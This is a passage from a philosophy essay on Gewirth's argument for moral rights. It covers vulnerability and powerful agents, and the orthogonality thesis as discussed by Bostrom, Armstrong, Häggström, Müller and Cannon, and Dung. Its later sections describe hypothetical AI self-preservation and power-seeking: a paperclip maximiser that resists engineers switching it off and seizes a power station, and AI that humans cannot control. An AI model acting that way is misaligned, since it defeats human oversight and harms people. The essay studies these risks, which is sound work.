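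Some philosophers keep a rich notion of agency and give up the claim that nobody can avoid it. Leffler cites Michael Bratman, who defends the norms of planning by appeal to their value for self-governance, and Caroline Arruda, who argues that we ought to be full-fledged agents because this lets us pursue other valuable projects. These may be good reasons, but they are the independent reasons to be an agent that Enoch asked for. An amoralist who can manage her own projects without the extra commitments will still ask what she lacks without them.

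*Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities* (Fix 2026) is on a different topic, the idea that people always see something good in what they do, but it suggests another way to soften the choice. Fix treats this idea as a claim about the capacity for action, and argues that apparent counterexamples can be genuine but unusual exercises of that capacity. A constitutivist might likewise say that a person who acted without some richer aim would still be an agent, only an odd one. That would bring more people under the norm. It would also weaken the charge against Albert, because he could go upstairs without the aim and not deny being an agent.

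The trade-off between thin and rich notions does not always hold. Euclid derived a great deal of geometry from a few postulates, and Gewirth would say that he does something similar. He defines an agent thinly enough that Albert cannot deny being one, and he claims to reach rights by reasoning alone, without adding to the definition. If every step were valid, he would have derived a rich conclusion from a thin definition. But unless the objections to stages II and III can be answered, an agent who must make demands on Brenda and treat her demands as binding is a richer kind of agent than the one Gewirth began with, and Albert can plan a burglary without being one.

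## Whether the need for freedom and well-being presupposes vulnerability

Even Gewirth's thin agent can lose things. Albert ought to defend his freedom because Brenda has locked him in the cellar, or because she might. He also needs gravity to walk downstairs, but he has no reason to defend it, since nobody can take it away. If the argument works only for beings that can lose what they need, then an ethics that is supposed to rest on reason alone also depends on the agent's vulnerability.

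Vulnerability here means exposure to losing what one needs. The challenge goes as follows:

1. An agent has reason to defend only what it could lose.
2. It has reason to claim a right only against agents who could take the thing away or withhold help in keeping it.
3. So stage I of Gewirth's argument applies only to agents that could lose their freedom or well-being, and stage II applies only to agents whom others could deprive of them.
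4. So the PGC binds vulnerable agents, and not every agent.

As the example of gravity shows, an agent can need something for all its purposes and never be in danger of losing it. This is why the first premise is about losing and not just needing.

Vulnerability might be a condition for Gewirth's argument to apply without justifying its conclusion, just as a promise requires someone to receive it although the promise itself creates the obligation. It therefore doesn't follow that human frailty, rather than reason, is the real source of moral duties, as some critics would conclude. A dependence on vulnerability would still be a serious problem for Gewirth, because he claimed that no agent could deny his principle.

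### What kind of vulnerability, and at which stage

Formosa, in *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*, analyses vulnerability as a relation between three things. Someone or something, *x*, is susceptible to a harm, *y*, from a source, *z*. The harm has to be bad for *x*, which is why we don't call a rock vulnerable even though it can break in half. Gewirth's argument might presuppose any of three vulnerabilities:

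- **A frail body.** Albert can break his leg on the cellar steps.
- **Dependence on conditions that can fail.** His torch can go out and his ladder can give way. An agent without a body could also depend on things that fail.
- **Exposure to interference by other agents.** Brenda can lock the door.

*Vulnerability and the Incompleteness of Practical Reason* divides the subject similarly, into susceptibility to time, to bodily needs and desires, and to other people. It treats these as constraints that shape practical reasoning rather than defects in it. Time is one of the conditions an agent can lack, and Albert has run out of it if he is still in the house at dawn.

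| Possible presupposition | Where it enters Gewirth's argument |
|---|---|
| A frail body | Not in any of the three stages, but only when someone works out what the PGC requires for human beings |
| Dependence on conditions that can fail | Stage I, when the agent concludes that it ought to defend its freedom and well-being |
| Exposure to other agents | Stage II, when the agent concludes that others ought not to interfere and ought to help |

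Stage III does not require Albert to be vulnerable in any further way. Beyleveld insists that universalisation does not appeal to Albert's needs at all. But stage III can extend to Brenda only what the earlier stages have established for Albert, so it also depends on whatever those stages presuppose.

Beyleveld's shorter argument for the PGC leaves out stage II. It still requires that Albert be able to lose his freedom and well-being, but it no longer matters whether Brenda could take them from him.

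### Four agents with less to lose

Suppose that Baal, the god whom Regan's Zeke worships, exists. Baal has purposes, such as getting people to perform his rituals, and he pursues them by sending dreams. His worshippers can frustrate these purposes by staying at home, but nothing can destroy, weaken or restrain him, so he cannot lose his ability to act. For Baal, the argument fails in stage I, at the step from needing the generic conditions to defending them. He has no reason to defend them, so he makes no claim that he would have to extend to Brenda.

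A Gewirthian could answer that Baal must still accept that *if* he could lose his powers, he ought to defend them. But this only commits him to agreeing that Brenda ought to defend hers. Beyleveld's formal principle goes further and requires each agent to respect whatever other agents must demand as agents. If Brenda must demand her freedom simply because she is an agent, Baal must respect that demand even though he never makes one himself. But Baal is an agent too and doesn't have to make it, so Brenda must make it because she is an agent *who can lose her freedom*, which Baal is not. Being an agent is then not enough to make the demand necessary, and Gewirth's argument gives Baal no duty to anyone weaker.

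An agent that others cannot reach is a less extreme case. Suppose a woman in a sealed station in orbit can drop heavy objects on any town, but nobody on the ground can harm her, help her or speak to her. Stage I applies to her because her air supply can break down. Stage II does not, because it would be pointless for her to demand that people leave her air alone when they cannot affect it. The full argument therefore gives her no duty to the people below. The shorter route still might, since she must accept that she ought to protect her own ability to act. Whether she must then protect theirs depends on the collective step, which has not been established even for Albert and Brenda.

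Real agents are hardly ever this safe. Formosa distinguishes a broad sense of vulnerability, being vulnerable to any degree, from a narrow sense, being more vulnerable than other people. Gewirth's argument requires only that agents be vulnerable in the broad sense. Even a dictator with a thousand bodyguards is vulnerable in this sense, since his cook could poison him. He must therefore make the same claim as everyone else and, if stage III works, he owes others as much as anyone does. In a pact for mutual protection, by contrast, he could bargain for lighter duties as he hired more guards.

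The third agent is a program that runs as a thousand identical copies in different places. If the copies together make up one agent, deleting one of them does it little damage, but a fault that spread to all of them would end it. It therefore has something to defend, and it has claims to make if other agents could cause the fault. If each copy is a separate agent, deleting a copy ends that agent, but it may not mind. Suppose its only purpose is that somebody should finish cataloguing a library. Any other copy can do this, so the instrumental principle doesn't require this one to preserve itself. The argument fails in this case because "my purpose requires me" doesn't follow from "my purpose requires an agent".

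The copy still has duties to others, including Brenda, if the later stages of the argument work. Beyleveld's agent ought to defend its ability to act *unless it is willing to accept the damage*, and the copy is willing. If stage II is sound, the copy still has the authority to refuse deletion or permit it. When it extends the same claim to Brenda, the exception applies only if *she* is willing. She has no copies and wants to live, so the copy cannot treat her as replaceable just because it is replaceable itself.

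Finally, suppose a man wants to ring a church bell at midnight and cares about nothing that will happen afterwards, even to himself. Until midnight he needs to be alive, awake and free. He is not a prospective agent in Gewirth's full sense, because he has no later purposes to provide for. But the exception that covered Regan's Joan also covers him, because at midnight he becomes willing to lose his ability to act.

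If Brenda blocks the belfry stairs at five to twelve, threatening him with prison will be useless. But if stages II and III are sound, he still must not push her down the stairs, because what he owes her depends on how long *she* wants to go on acting, and her plans extend into next year.

### Whether every agent is vulnerable

Gewirthians usually reply that the generic conditions are abstract, and that what they consist of depends on an agent's constitution. Formosa defends Kant in the same way. He says that the categorical imperative does not depend on experience, but that we need experience to apply it, so it can ground different duties for different species of finite rational beings. A species whose members could read each other's minds, for example, might have little use for a duty not to lie.

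This reply shows that the argument does not presuppose a frail body. But it doesn't address the case of Baal, because he cannot lose the generic conditions, no matter how abstractly we describe them.

Beyleveld gives a bolder reply when answering two other critics, Thom Brooks and Diane Sankey, who accuse Gewirthians of privileging reason over emotion and sensibility. He lists capabilities that all agents must have, human or not, including feeling, desiring and vulnerability. By "vulnerability" he means having ends that can be thwarted and needing means to achieve them. On this view, the argument has no hidden premise about vulnerability, because being vulnerable is part of being an agent.

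This is partly plausible, since a being whose wishes came true as soon as it had them would never need to do anything, and it is hard to see why we should call it an agent. But having ends that can be thwarted is a weaker kind of vulnerability than stage I requires. A chess player can lose every game without losing her ability to play. Similarly, an empty temple frustrates Baal's purposes but leaves his powers intact. Beyleveld needs to show that any agent whose ends can be thwarted can also lose what it needs to pursue any ends at all.

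### Beyleveld on hope and fear

Beyleveld comes closer to showing this when he argues that agents are essentially hoping and fearing beings. In *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason*, he defines hoping that something is so as favouring it without believing either that it is so or that it isn't. To fear something is to hope that it is not so. On the stairs, Albert hopes that Brenda is asleep, so he also fears that she is awake.

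Beyleveld thinks agents are in this position about the most basic facts of their existence. An agent must see herself both as a particular being, with inclinations she did not choose, and as someone with the power to choose. She cannot regard an action as both free and determined in the same respect. Kant gave priority to freedom and concluded that agents must believe in it. Beyleveld argues instead that an agent must suspend belief in both free will and determinism, and so can only hope that she is free. He says the same about immortality and the existence of God. She cannot predict or will everything that happens to her, which suggests there is a world she doesn't control, but reason alone cannot make her certain of what lies beyond it. In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw*, Beyleveld and Brownsword (2001) connect this condition with dignity, which they describe partly as a virtue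 of acting responsibly amid existential anxiety.

A Gewirthian could use this account to claim that the argument applies to Baal after all. Baal may be indestructible, but he cannot be certain of it. A dialectically necessary argument concerns what agents must accept about themselves. If no agent can be certain that its powers are secure, perhaps every agent must believe it could lose them. Baal would then have to accept that he ought to defend his powers.

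This concedes that the argument is addressed to beings for whom something is at stake and in doubt. But it answers the charge that Gewirth has tacitly assumed a fact about human beings, because Beyleveld tries to derive the doubt from what any agent must think about itself. If the derivation works, it helps with stage I but much less with stage II. Baal may wonder whether some unknown power could end him and still be as confident that Brenda can't end him as Albert is that a moth can't kill him. In that case Baal has no reason to demand anything of her.

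Beyleveld's definition of fear also covers very mild cases. A man who hopes for sun at his picnic fears rain in this sense, though rain would not affect his ability to act. So showing that every agent hopes and fears does not by itself show that every agent could lose its freedom or well-being.

### Kant's holy will

Kant's holy will might seem to be another exception. It has no inclinations that could lead it away from the moral law, so it always does what the law requires. Imperatives do not apply to it, because it makes no sense to tell someone what she ought to do if she could not do otherwise. For Kant, the moral law still holds for a holy will, but it describes how that will acts, much as a law of nature describes how a planet moves.

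Beyleveld rejects this picture. In his view, a being with no inclinations would not be any agent in particular, so the moral law can exist only as an imperative. This fits his account of agents as beings who hope and fear, but it means giving up Kant's claim that the law holds for every rational will, while the word "ought" applies only to imperfect ones.

A holy will also differs from an invulnerable one, because an agent can be open to harm without being open to temptation, or the reverse. A saint on her deathbed might feel no temptation even though she is about to lose everything. Baal, who cannot lose anything, might well be tempted to burn down a village that neglects his rituals, so he falls under Kant's imperatives. The Formula of Humanity would forbid him to use Brenda merely as a means, even though he cannot be harmed himself.

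On Formosa's account of Kant's formula, a duty depends on the vulnerability of the people it protects. In his example, Michael and Mary can both be deceived, though Mary is much easier to deceive. This is enough to give other people a duty not to deceive either of them, whether or not those people can be deceived themselves. Gewirth's argument starts instead from the agent's own vulnerability. Kant's formula therefore handles powerful agents better than Gewirth's argument does, provided that Kant can establish it.

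Kant sometimes relies on the agent's own needs. In the *Groundwork*, he considers a prosperous man who would rather not help anybody. Kant argues that the man cannot will that everyone adopt this maxim, because he may one day need other people's love and sympathy. Baal will never need these, so this argument for a duty to help has no more force for him than Gewirth's does.

### MacIntyre and the ethics of vulnerability

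Some philosophers think vulnerability should be the acknowledged starting point of ethics. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre points out that people who are ill, injured, hungry or under attack usually owe their survival to others. He complains that moral philosophers from Plato onwards have mentioned this only in passing, and that when sick and disabled people do appear in their books, they are objects of benevolence for agents who seem "continuously rational, healthy and untroubled". MacIntyre thinks the virtues of an independent reasoner depend on what he calls the virtues of acknowledged dependence.

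Magni (2020), in *Vulnerability and Agency*, draws on MacIntyre to argue that vulnerability is part of what makes someone an agent. To act is to have an effect on the world, and that effect depends on how other people respond. Albert can carry the silver home by himself, but he can sell it only if somebody will buy it. If all action depended on others in this way, every agent would be exposed to them before stage II began. But a castaway who builds a raft depends on the wood and the weather, not on anybody's response.

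MacIntyre's complaint does apply to Albert, who is introduced on the stairs as a healthy adult with no past. Ken Westphal made a related criticism of Beyleveld, arguing that people need the cooperation of others to *become* rational agents. Beyleveld replied that generic conditions are things an existing agent needs for its purposes, so they exclude what it once needed to become an agent. He also asked why this kind of dependence would oblige anyone to respect people who do not respect her in return. Both points seem fair. Albert's mother fed him when he was small, but it does not follow that he owes anything to Brenda.

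Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013), in *Vulnerability*, classify the sources of vulnerability more carefully. Magni explains their categories roughly as follows:

- **Inherent** vulnerability comes from having a body, having needs and depending on others.
- **Situational** vulnerability comes from particular circumstances, such as being homeless or a refugee.
- **Pathogenic** vulnerability comes from bad relationships or injustice, or from measures that harm the people they are meant to protect.

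Mackenzie and her colleagues also distinguish dispositional vulnerability, a susceptibility that may not be causing trouble yet, from occurrent vulnerability, which already is. Gewirth's argument needs only the dispositional kind, because Albert must claim his freedom whether or not anyone has locked him up. The sources of vulnerability matter more for applying the PGC. Suppose a disabled woman's carer uses her dependence to control her. If a court tries to protect her by giving the carer more authority over her, it will make her less free.

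The classification does not explain why anyone has a duty to vulnerable people, and is not meant to. Mackenzie and colleagues list that among the questions an ethics of vulnerability must answer. They also report Judith Butler's view that the body's exposure to others can provoke violence and contempt as well as care. For example, Albert may see that Brenda is alone and asleep and regard this as an opportunity to harm her.

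The Barcelona Declaration, a set of bioethical principles that a group of European researchers adopted in 1998, makes a very strong claim for vulnerability. In a passage that Magni quotes, it says that the finitude and fragility of life "grounds the possibility and necessity for all morality" in beings capable of autonomy. It is plausible that vulnerability makes morality possible, since morality would apply to much less if nobody could be hurt. But the claim that vulnerability makes morality necessary needs an argument, and an amoralist will ask for one, as she asked Gewirth.

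Shrader-Frechette (2002), in *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability*, raises a practical problem for MacIntyre. In August 2000, the Taliban closed bakeries in Kabul that employed widows, many of whom were destitute. She asks what MacIntyre's philosophy could do to protect them, given that he had compared belief in human rights to belief in witches and unicorns. She argues that MacIntyre rejects rights without offering anything strong enough to replace them, though she does not claim that a theory of rights is better than every alternative. Gewirth at least tries to provide a strong enough basis for protecting the widows. If his argument succeeded, they would have a claim that did not depend on local tradition or anyone's sympathy.

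### Whether Nagel escapes the challenge

Nagel's argument starts from a person's conception of herself as one among others who are equally real, so it doesn't need the premise that she could lose anything. Baal can think of himself in this way. He has reasons to act, such as his reason to send dreams. If Nagel had shown that all reasons are objective, Brenda's headache would give Baal a reason to relieve it. The woman in orbit would also have a reason not to drop things on people, even though they can do nothing to her. The argument of *The Possibility of Altruism* therefore avoids the challenge that defeats Gewirth's argument in Baal's case.

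The everyday version of Nagel's argument does not avoid this problem so easily. If someone asks Baal how he would like it if others tormented *him*, he can truthfully answer that nobody could. He might still imagine being Brenda, but then he would be relying on her vulnerability rather than his own.

Nagel's examples mostly involve pain, but the 1970 argument is not limited to it. It implies that Baal would still have a reason to help another god finish a temple in a world where nobody could suffer. Nagel later gave up this broader claim but kept the one about suffering. So on his later view, many of our reasons to help others depend on whether they can suffer, but not on whether we can.

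This makes Nagel's approach more promising for dealing with powerful agents, but Sturgeon's objections to the charge of solipsism apply to Baal's case as much as to Albert's.

### Presupposing vulnerability without feeling it

If Gewirth's argument presupposes vulnerability, it does not follow that an agent must feel vulnerable. Albert can sit calmly in the cellar, work out that he will run short of water by Tuesday and start on the hinges. He needs to believe that he could lose something he needs, but he doesn't need to be afraid. (Beyleveld's "fear" requires only a wish and some uncertainty.)

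An agent can also be wrong about how vulnerable it is. Suppose Albert is young and sincerely believes that nothing bad could ever happen to him. His mistake seems to be about his body and his luck, and he could make it while fully understanding what an agent is. If he then declines to claim any rights, Gewirth can correct his facts but cannot easily accuse him of contradicting himself. Beyleveld's account of hope and fear would help Gewirth if it showed that no agent can reasonably be certain of its own safety.

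Recognising someone else's vulnerability does not require sympathy either. Albert knows that Brenda can be hurt, which is why he might threaten her. If stage III worked, this knowledge and the claim he makes for himself would be enough to show that he ought not to hurt her, even if he did not share her fear.

Feeling may still matter for noticing what people need and acting on it. *A Respect-Based Approach to Vulnerability (2026)* criticises Michael Slote's empathy-based account and proposes a Kantian model in which respect is the central emotion. This would suit a rationalist better, because we can respect people whose feelings we do not share. But the model concerns how agents come to recognise vulnerability and care for one another, whereas Gewirth's argument concerns what they must accept. An Albert with no fellow feeling could follow every step of that argument and might still fail to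 notice Brenda's terror if she spoke to him calmly.

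## What the orthogonality thesis says, and whether these arguments contradict it

Albert's motives are familiar, but an artificial agent could have aims very different from a human's. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagined machines whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He argued that such a machine could be extremely intelligent. Bostrom and the rationalists can both be right. Their views appear to conflict because, if Gewirth or Nagel is right, any agent that reasons well enough seems bound to discover that other people matter.

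### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants as independent of each other, like two axes at right angles. In principle, he says, an agent could have "more or less any final goal" however intelligent it was. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else.

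The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system could not store a very complicated goal, and a machine that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more cautious version of the thesis, that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good.

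The thesis resembles Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, nothing a machine learned could by itself change what it wanted. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

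Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom also allows that there might be objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, since a machine could be a superb planner and still lack some faculty needed to understand them.

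This reply is weaker against Gewirth than against Parfit. Parfit thinks some preferences are irrational however well someone pursues them, and a machine can lack that kind of rationality. Gewirth starts from the instrumental principle, which is close to what Bostrom calls intelligence, and claims that the rest follows by consistency. If his argument worked, a perfect planner would have most of what it needed to derive the PGC.

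### Armstrong's narrower version

Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. It is hard to see how a machine that wanted to be much less efficient could have become intelligent. He therefore defends a restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. He makes a weaker claim about machines that people could actually build, that high intelligence constrains their goals very little.

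1. **Agents in theory.** Take any goal whose achievement a machine could measure, and reward an agent for achieving it. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeker, would pursue the reward about as well as any agent could, whatever the reward was for. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But a being with such powers could try to design a machine that served its goal and could exist in our world. If it would succeed, that machine is possible.
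2. **Machines at the human level.** Human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and people who could build a human-level machine could probably give it any of them. They could go further by combining two parts in one machine: a capable planner that wants above all to survive, and a simple monitor that erases the planner unless it makes paperclips.
3. **Superhuman machines.** Suppose that all superintelligent machines ended up with the same few goals. Anyone who tried to build one with a different goal would then fail, even if they knew about the danger and did everything they could to avoid it. Nobody could build an "Oracle" either, a superintelligent machine that answers questions accurately. If somebody did, a human-level machine with any goal at all could ask it what to do next.

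The third step is the most persuasive, because it is hard to believe that a machine would need the right values to answer questions about the world. The second step proves less, because the threatened planner makes paperclips to stay alive and its own final goal has not changed. Armstrong can reply that the machine as a whole pursues paperclips, since he counts anything as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. That is enough for somebody worried about what the machine will do. But Gewirth's argument is addressed to agents who judge that their purposes are worth achieving, and the only part of this machine that might make such judgements is the planner, which cares about survival.

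Armstrong cites Gewirth, along with Kornai's proposal to build on Gewirth's work, as an example of the view he opposes. He describes the PGC as a principle that "causes them to behave" in accordance with other agents' rights. This misstates Gewirth's conclusion, which is that an agent who violates the PGC contradicts itself. That contradiction need not stop the agent from violating it. In a note to the forum version of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that his paper would succeed if it forced his opponents to offer positive arguments instead of assuming that a clever machine would find the right morality. Gewirth had offered a positive argument, but he did not argue that clever agents will behave well.

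### Why both can be true

Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, while Gewirth's conclusion is about what an agent must accept to be consistent. The two are compatible because inconsistent minds are possible. If stages II and III of Gewirth's argument succeed, Albert is making a mistake as he climbs the stairs, but he can still climb them. Beyleveld's position even requires such agents to be possible, since he holds that the PGC can be an imperative only for someone able to break it. Nagel likewise accused the egoist of practical solipsism without denying that egoists could exist.

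To refute Bostrom, a Gewirthian would need several premises in addition to a sound argument for the PGC:

1. Highly intelligent systems are agents in Gewirth's sense.
2. Intelligence includes the kind of rationality that the argument appeals to, which is consistency about what it is to be an agent as well as skill in choosing means.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would work through the argument and see that it is sound.
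4. Seeing this would change the agent's final goals.

The premise about rationality is somewhat plausible, because a good planner has to avoid many contradictions. An engineer who believes both that a beam will hold and that it will not is likely to build a bad bridge. But a contradiction about Brenda's rights does no damage to Albert's plans for the burglary, and he might be a better burglar if he never thought about it. A planner that tolerated contradictions might have trouble confining them to harmless topics. That is a reason to expect consistency in general, but it doesn't prove that intelligence requires consistency about Brenda's rights.

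An intelligent agent might also never consider the argument. Mathematicians have not worked out most of the consequences of their axioms, and a machine calculating digits of pi may have no reason to study moral philosophy. A machine that learns from human writing is less likely to miss the argument, since it could come across Gewirth's book.

The premise about changing goals is much harder to defend, partly because the PGC limits what agents may do to others while pursuing their aims but does not tell them what to aim at. A machine could accept the PGC, act on it and go on making paperclips, provided it bought its wire honestly and helped people in serious need when this required little sacrifice. If every agent complied with the PGC, only some final goals would therefore be ruled out, such as making as many paperclips as possible whatever happens to anyone else. Nagel's 1970 conclusion restricts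 final goals more, because an agent that acted on it would have to promote other people's interests for their own sake, which would give it new final goals.

An agent could acquire moral goals without losing its old ones. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, argues that a superintelligent machine's goals might conflict so badly that it could not act at all. The machine would then be less dangerous, but its inaction would hardly amount to respect for anyone's rights.

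### The paperclip maximiser

Whether a paperclip maximiser is an agent in Gewirth's sense depends on how it works. Suppose it is only a search procedure that generates possible plans, predicts how many paperclips each would produce and carries out the plan predicted to produce the most. Nothing in this process amounts to judging that paperclips are worth making or asking what it ought to do. Gewirth's argument therefore does not apply to the machine, just as constitutivists deny that reasons apply to Enoch's shmagent, but the machine could still melt down Brenda's silver for wire.

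A more reflective maximiser would regard paperclips as worth making, weigh considerations for and against its plans, and ask what it ought to do. The fact that its designers gave it its goal does not obviously disqualify it as an agent. Albert did not choose to like silver either, and Beyleveld requires only that an agent have a positive attitude to its purpose and not feel compelled to have it. The reflective maximiser resembles one of Leffler's Martians, who weigh considerations without acting on laws they could will for everyone. Korsgaard would deny that it is an agent, so her argument cannot show that it is making a mistake. Gewirth's less demanding definition includes it, so his argument can at least begin.

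| Stage | What the argument asks the maximiser to accept | What the maximiser can reply |
|---|---|---|
| I | It ought to defend its ability to act, unless it is willing to lose it | It agrees, as long as its survival means more paperclips |
| II | The engineers ought not to switch it off | It will resist them, but it does not think they are doing wrong |
| III | It ought to respect the engineers' freedom and well-being | Their needs give them reasons, but give it none |

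Stage I closely resembles a second thesis of Bostrom's, the instrumental convergence thesis. It says that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence and keeping one's present goals. Armstrong compares such goals with Rawls's "primary goods", which people have reason to want whatever else they want. Gewirth's generic conditions play a similar part in his argument, but Bostrom uses these needs to predict what an agent will do, whereas Gewirth uses them to work out what it must claim as a right. The maximiser's need for electricity, which is supposed to be its first step towards morality, also gives it a reason to seize the power station.

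The reflective maximiser therefore escapes Gewirth's argument at the same points as Albert, and its strange purpose makes little difference. If someone repaired stages II and III, the maximiser would contradict itself but might still keep its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why it might not. Suppose the maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. It needs a criterion for comparing the two, and since its goal is still to make paperclips, it chooses the one that would lead to more paperclips. That will usually be its current goal, so the machine can reflect on its goal at length without changing it.

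In some circumstances, though, a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine captures the maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use cases like this, which depend on an agent's surroundings, to distinguish two versions of Bostrom's thesis. According to the strong version, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in every environment. Their cases count against this version but not against the weak one, which requires only that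 each such combination be possible in some environment.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximiser could not come to see, by some more fundamental measure, that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that the real goal of a machine that did so would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to maximise them. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable, narrow final goal. A Gewirthian would say that the maximiser already has a second criterion, its own consistency as an agent, and need not judge everything by the number of paperclips. But this reply works only if the machine cares about being consistent even when that means making fewer paperclips.

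### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the use that people make of Bostrom's thesis. They set out the standard case for thinking that AI could destroy humanity as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and human beings could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

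Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each, which makes the argument invalid. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the many-sided kind that people have. In the orthogonality premise, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not help. People can reflect on their goals and revise them on ethical grounds. A machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too, which makes the orthogonality premise doubtful. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might play Go better than anyone while knowing nothing about the world outside the board, so it is hard to see why it would be dangerous. To threaten anyone, it would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example,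 that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realise this could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Electricity, banks and human beings affect a machine's chances of winning at Go, so it has an instrumental reason to learn about them. It could also consider moral claims, but considering a claim doesn't mean concluding that it is true. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is not better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

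He seems right about the danger. A planner can learn more and more about the world while pursuing the same narrow goal, as a general can study an enemy's religion to win a war. His treatment of "better" is less convincing, since the machine could understand that people use the word differently. Häggström also has an answer to this, which is that the machine could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and not care about either.

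Müller and Cannon therefore need a standard for judging goals that a machine would have to accept whatever goals it already had. Gewirth, whom neither they nor Häggström cites, claimed to have found one. If his argument succeeded, the machine could not dismiss the standard as one more human preference, because the argument starts from the machine's own purpose. But because of the gaps in stages II and III, the argument does not yet establish that standard.

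### Does general ability bring moral ability with it?

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that agents might not be able to develop intelligence fully without developing moral sensitivity. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports that Railton cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If learning what matters morally and learning about the rest of the world depend on each other, a machine with very high general intelligence might also respond to moral considerations, and engineers could not easily remove this sensitivity without making the machine less intelligent.

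Dung answers that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. Bostrom's thesis separates intelligence only from final goals, so it is compatible with a superintelligent machine knowing a great deal about ethics. Such a machine might write better ethics papers than anyone and still not care about acting on them. Someone who wants her football team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other side, since her team would then be less likely to win. For the same reason, Dung argues, a machine that wants only paperclips will usually have no reason to bring its goals into line with its moral knowledge.

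People do revise their goals. Dung replies that if final goals are more like the basic drives for food and oxygen, people do not revise those either. He adds that training may set a machine's goals by a process unrelated to its reasoning, even if people's goals and reasoning are more closely connected.

His distinction between understanding and motivation answers anyone who thinks a machine will become good simply by acquiring moral knowledge. It does not fully answer Railton, who wrote of being "appropriately responsive" to ethically relevant features. If this means being moved by them, Railton is suggesting that the same process of learning shapes abilities and motives together. Pointing out that knowing and caring are different does not settle whether minds develop this way. But Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence must be moral. Dung rightly says that Railton's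 view is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, although it would make a dangerous superintelligence less likely.

Examples of brilliant people prove little either way. In his summary of the paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who fled were Jewish and needed no special moral insight to see what was wrong with the regime. Armstrong replies to such cases by listing gifted scientists who did terrible things or held terrible views, including Philipp Lenard, Shirō Ishii and Ted Kaczynski.

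### Moral realism and internalism

A more ambitious argument tries to make moral behaviour inevitable. Dung attributes it to a paper that Häggström published in 2018. It combines three views:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent being could know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

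A superintelligent machine would then know what it ought to do and be motivated to do it. Each of these views is fairly popular on its own. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. Dung points out that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer people may accept the views together.

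Many internalists also accept only a weaker version, in which a moral judgement motivates someone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Even if a moral judgement did motivate a machine, the machine might, like Albert, want something else more.

For the sake of argument, Dung grants strong internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement always motivates. He argues that it still gives no reassurance, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Strong internalists can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might answer every question correctly and never be moved by her answers. They say only that she is not sincerely judging that she ought to act. Likewise, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, they will conclude that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

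An opponent could object that a machine unable to make genuine moral judgements would have a serious gap in its understanding and so would not be superintelligent. Dung answers that the machine lacks motivation rather than understanding, and that it could still predict and plan better than anyone. That seems correct if "intelligence" is meant in Bostrom's sense.

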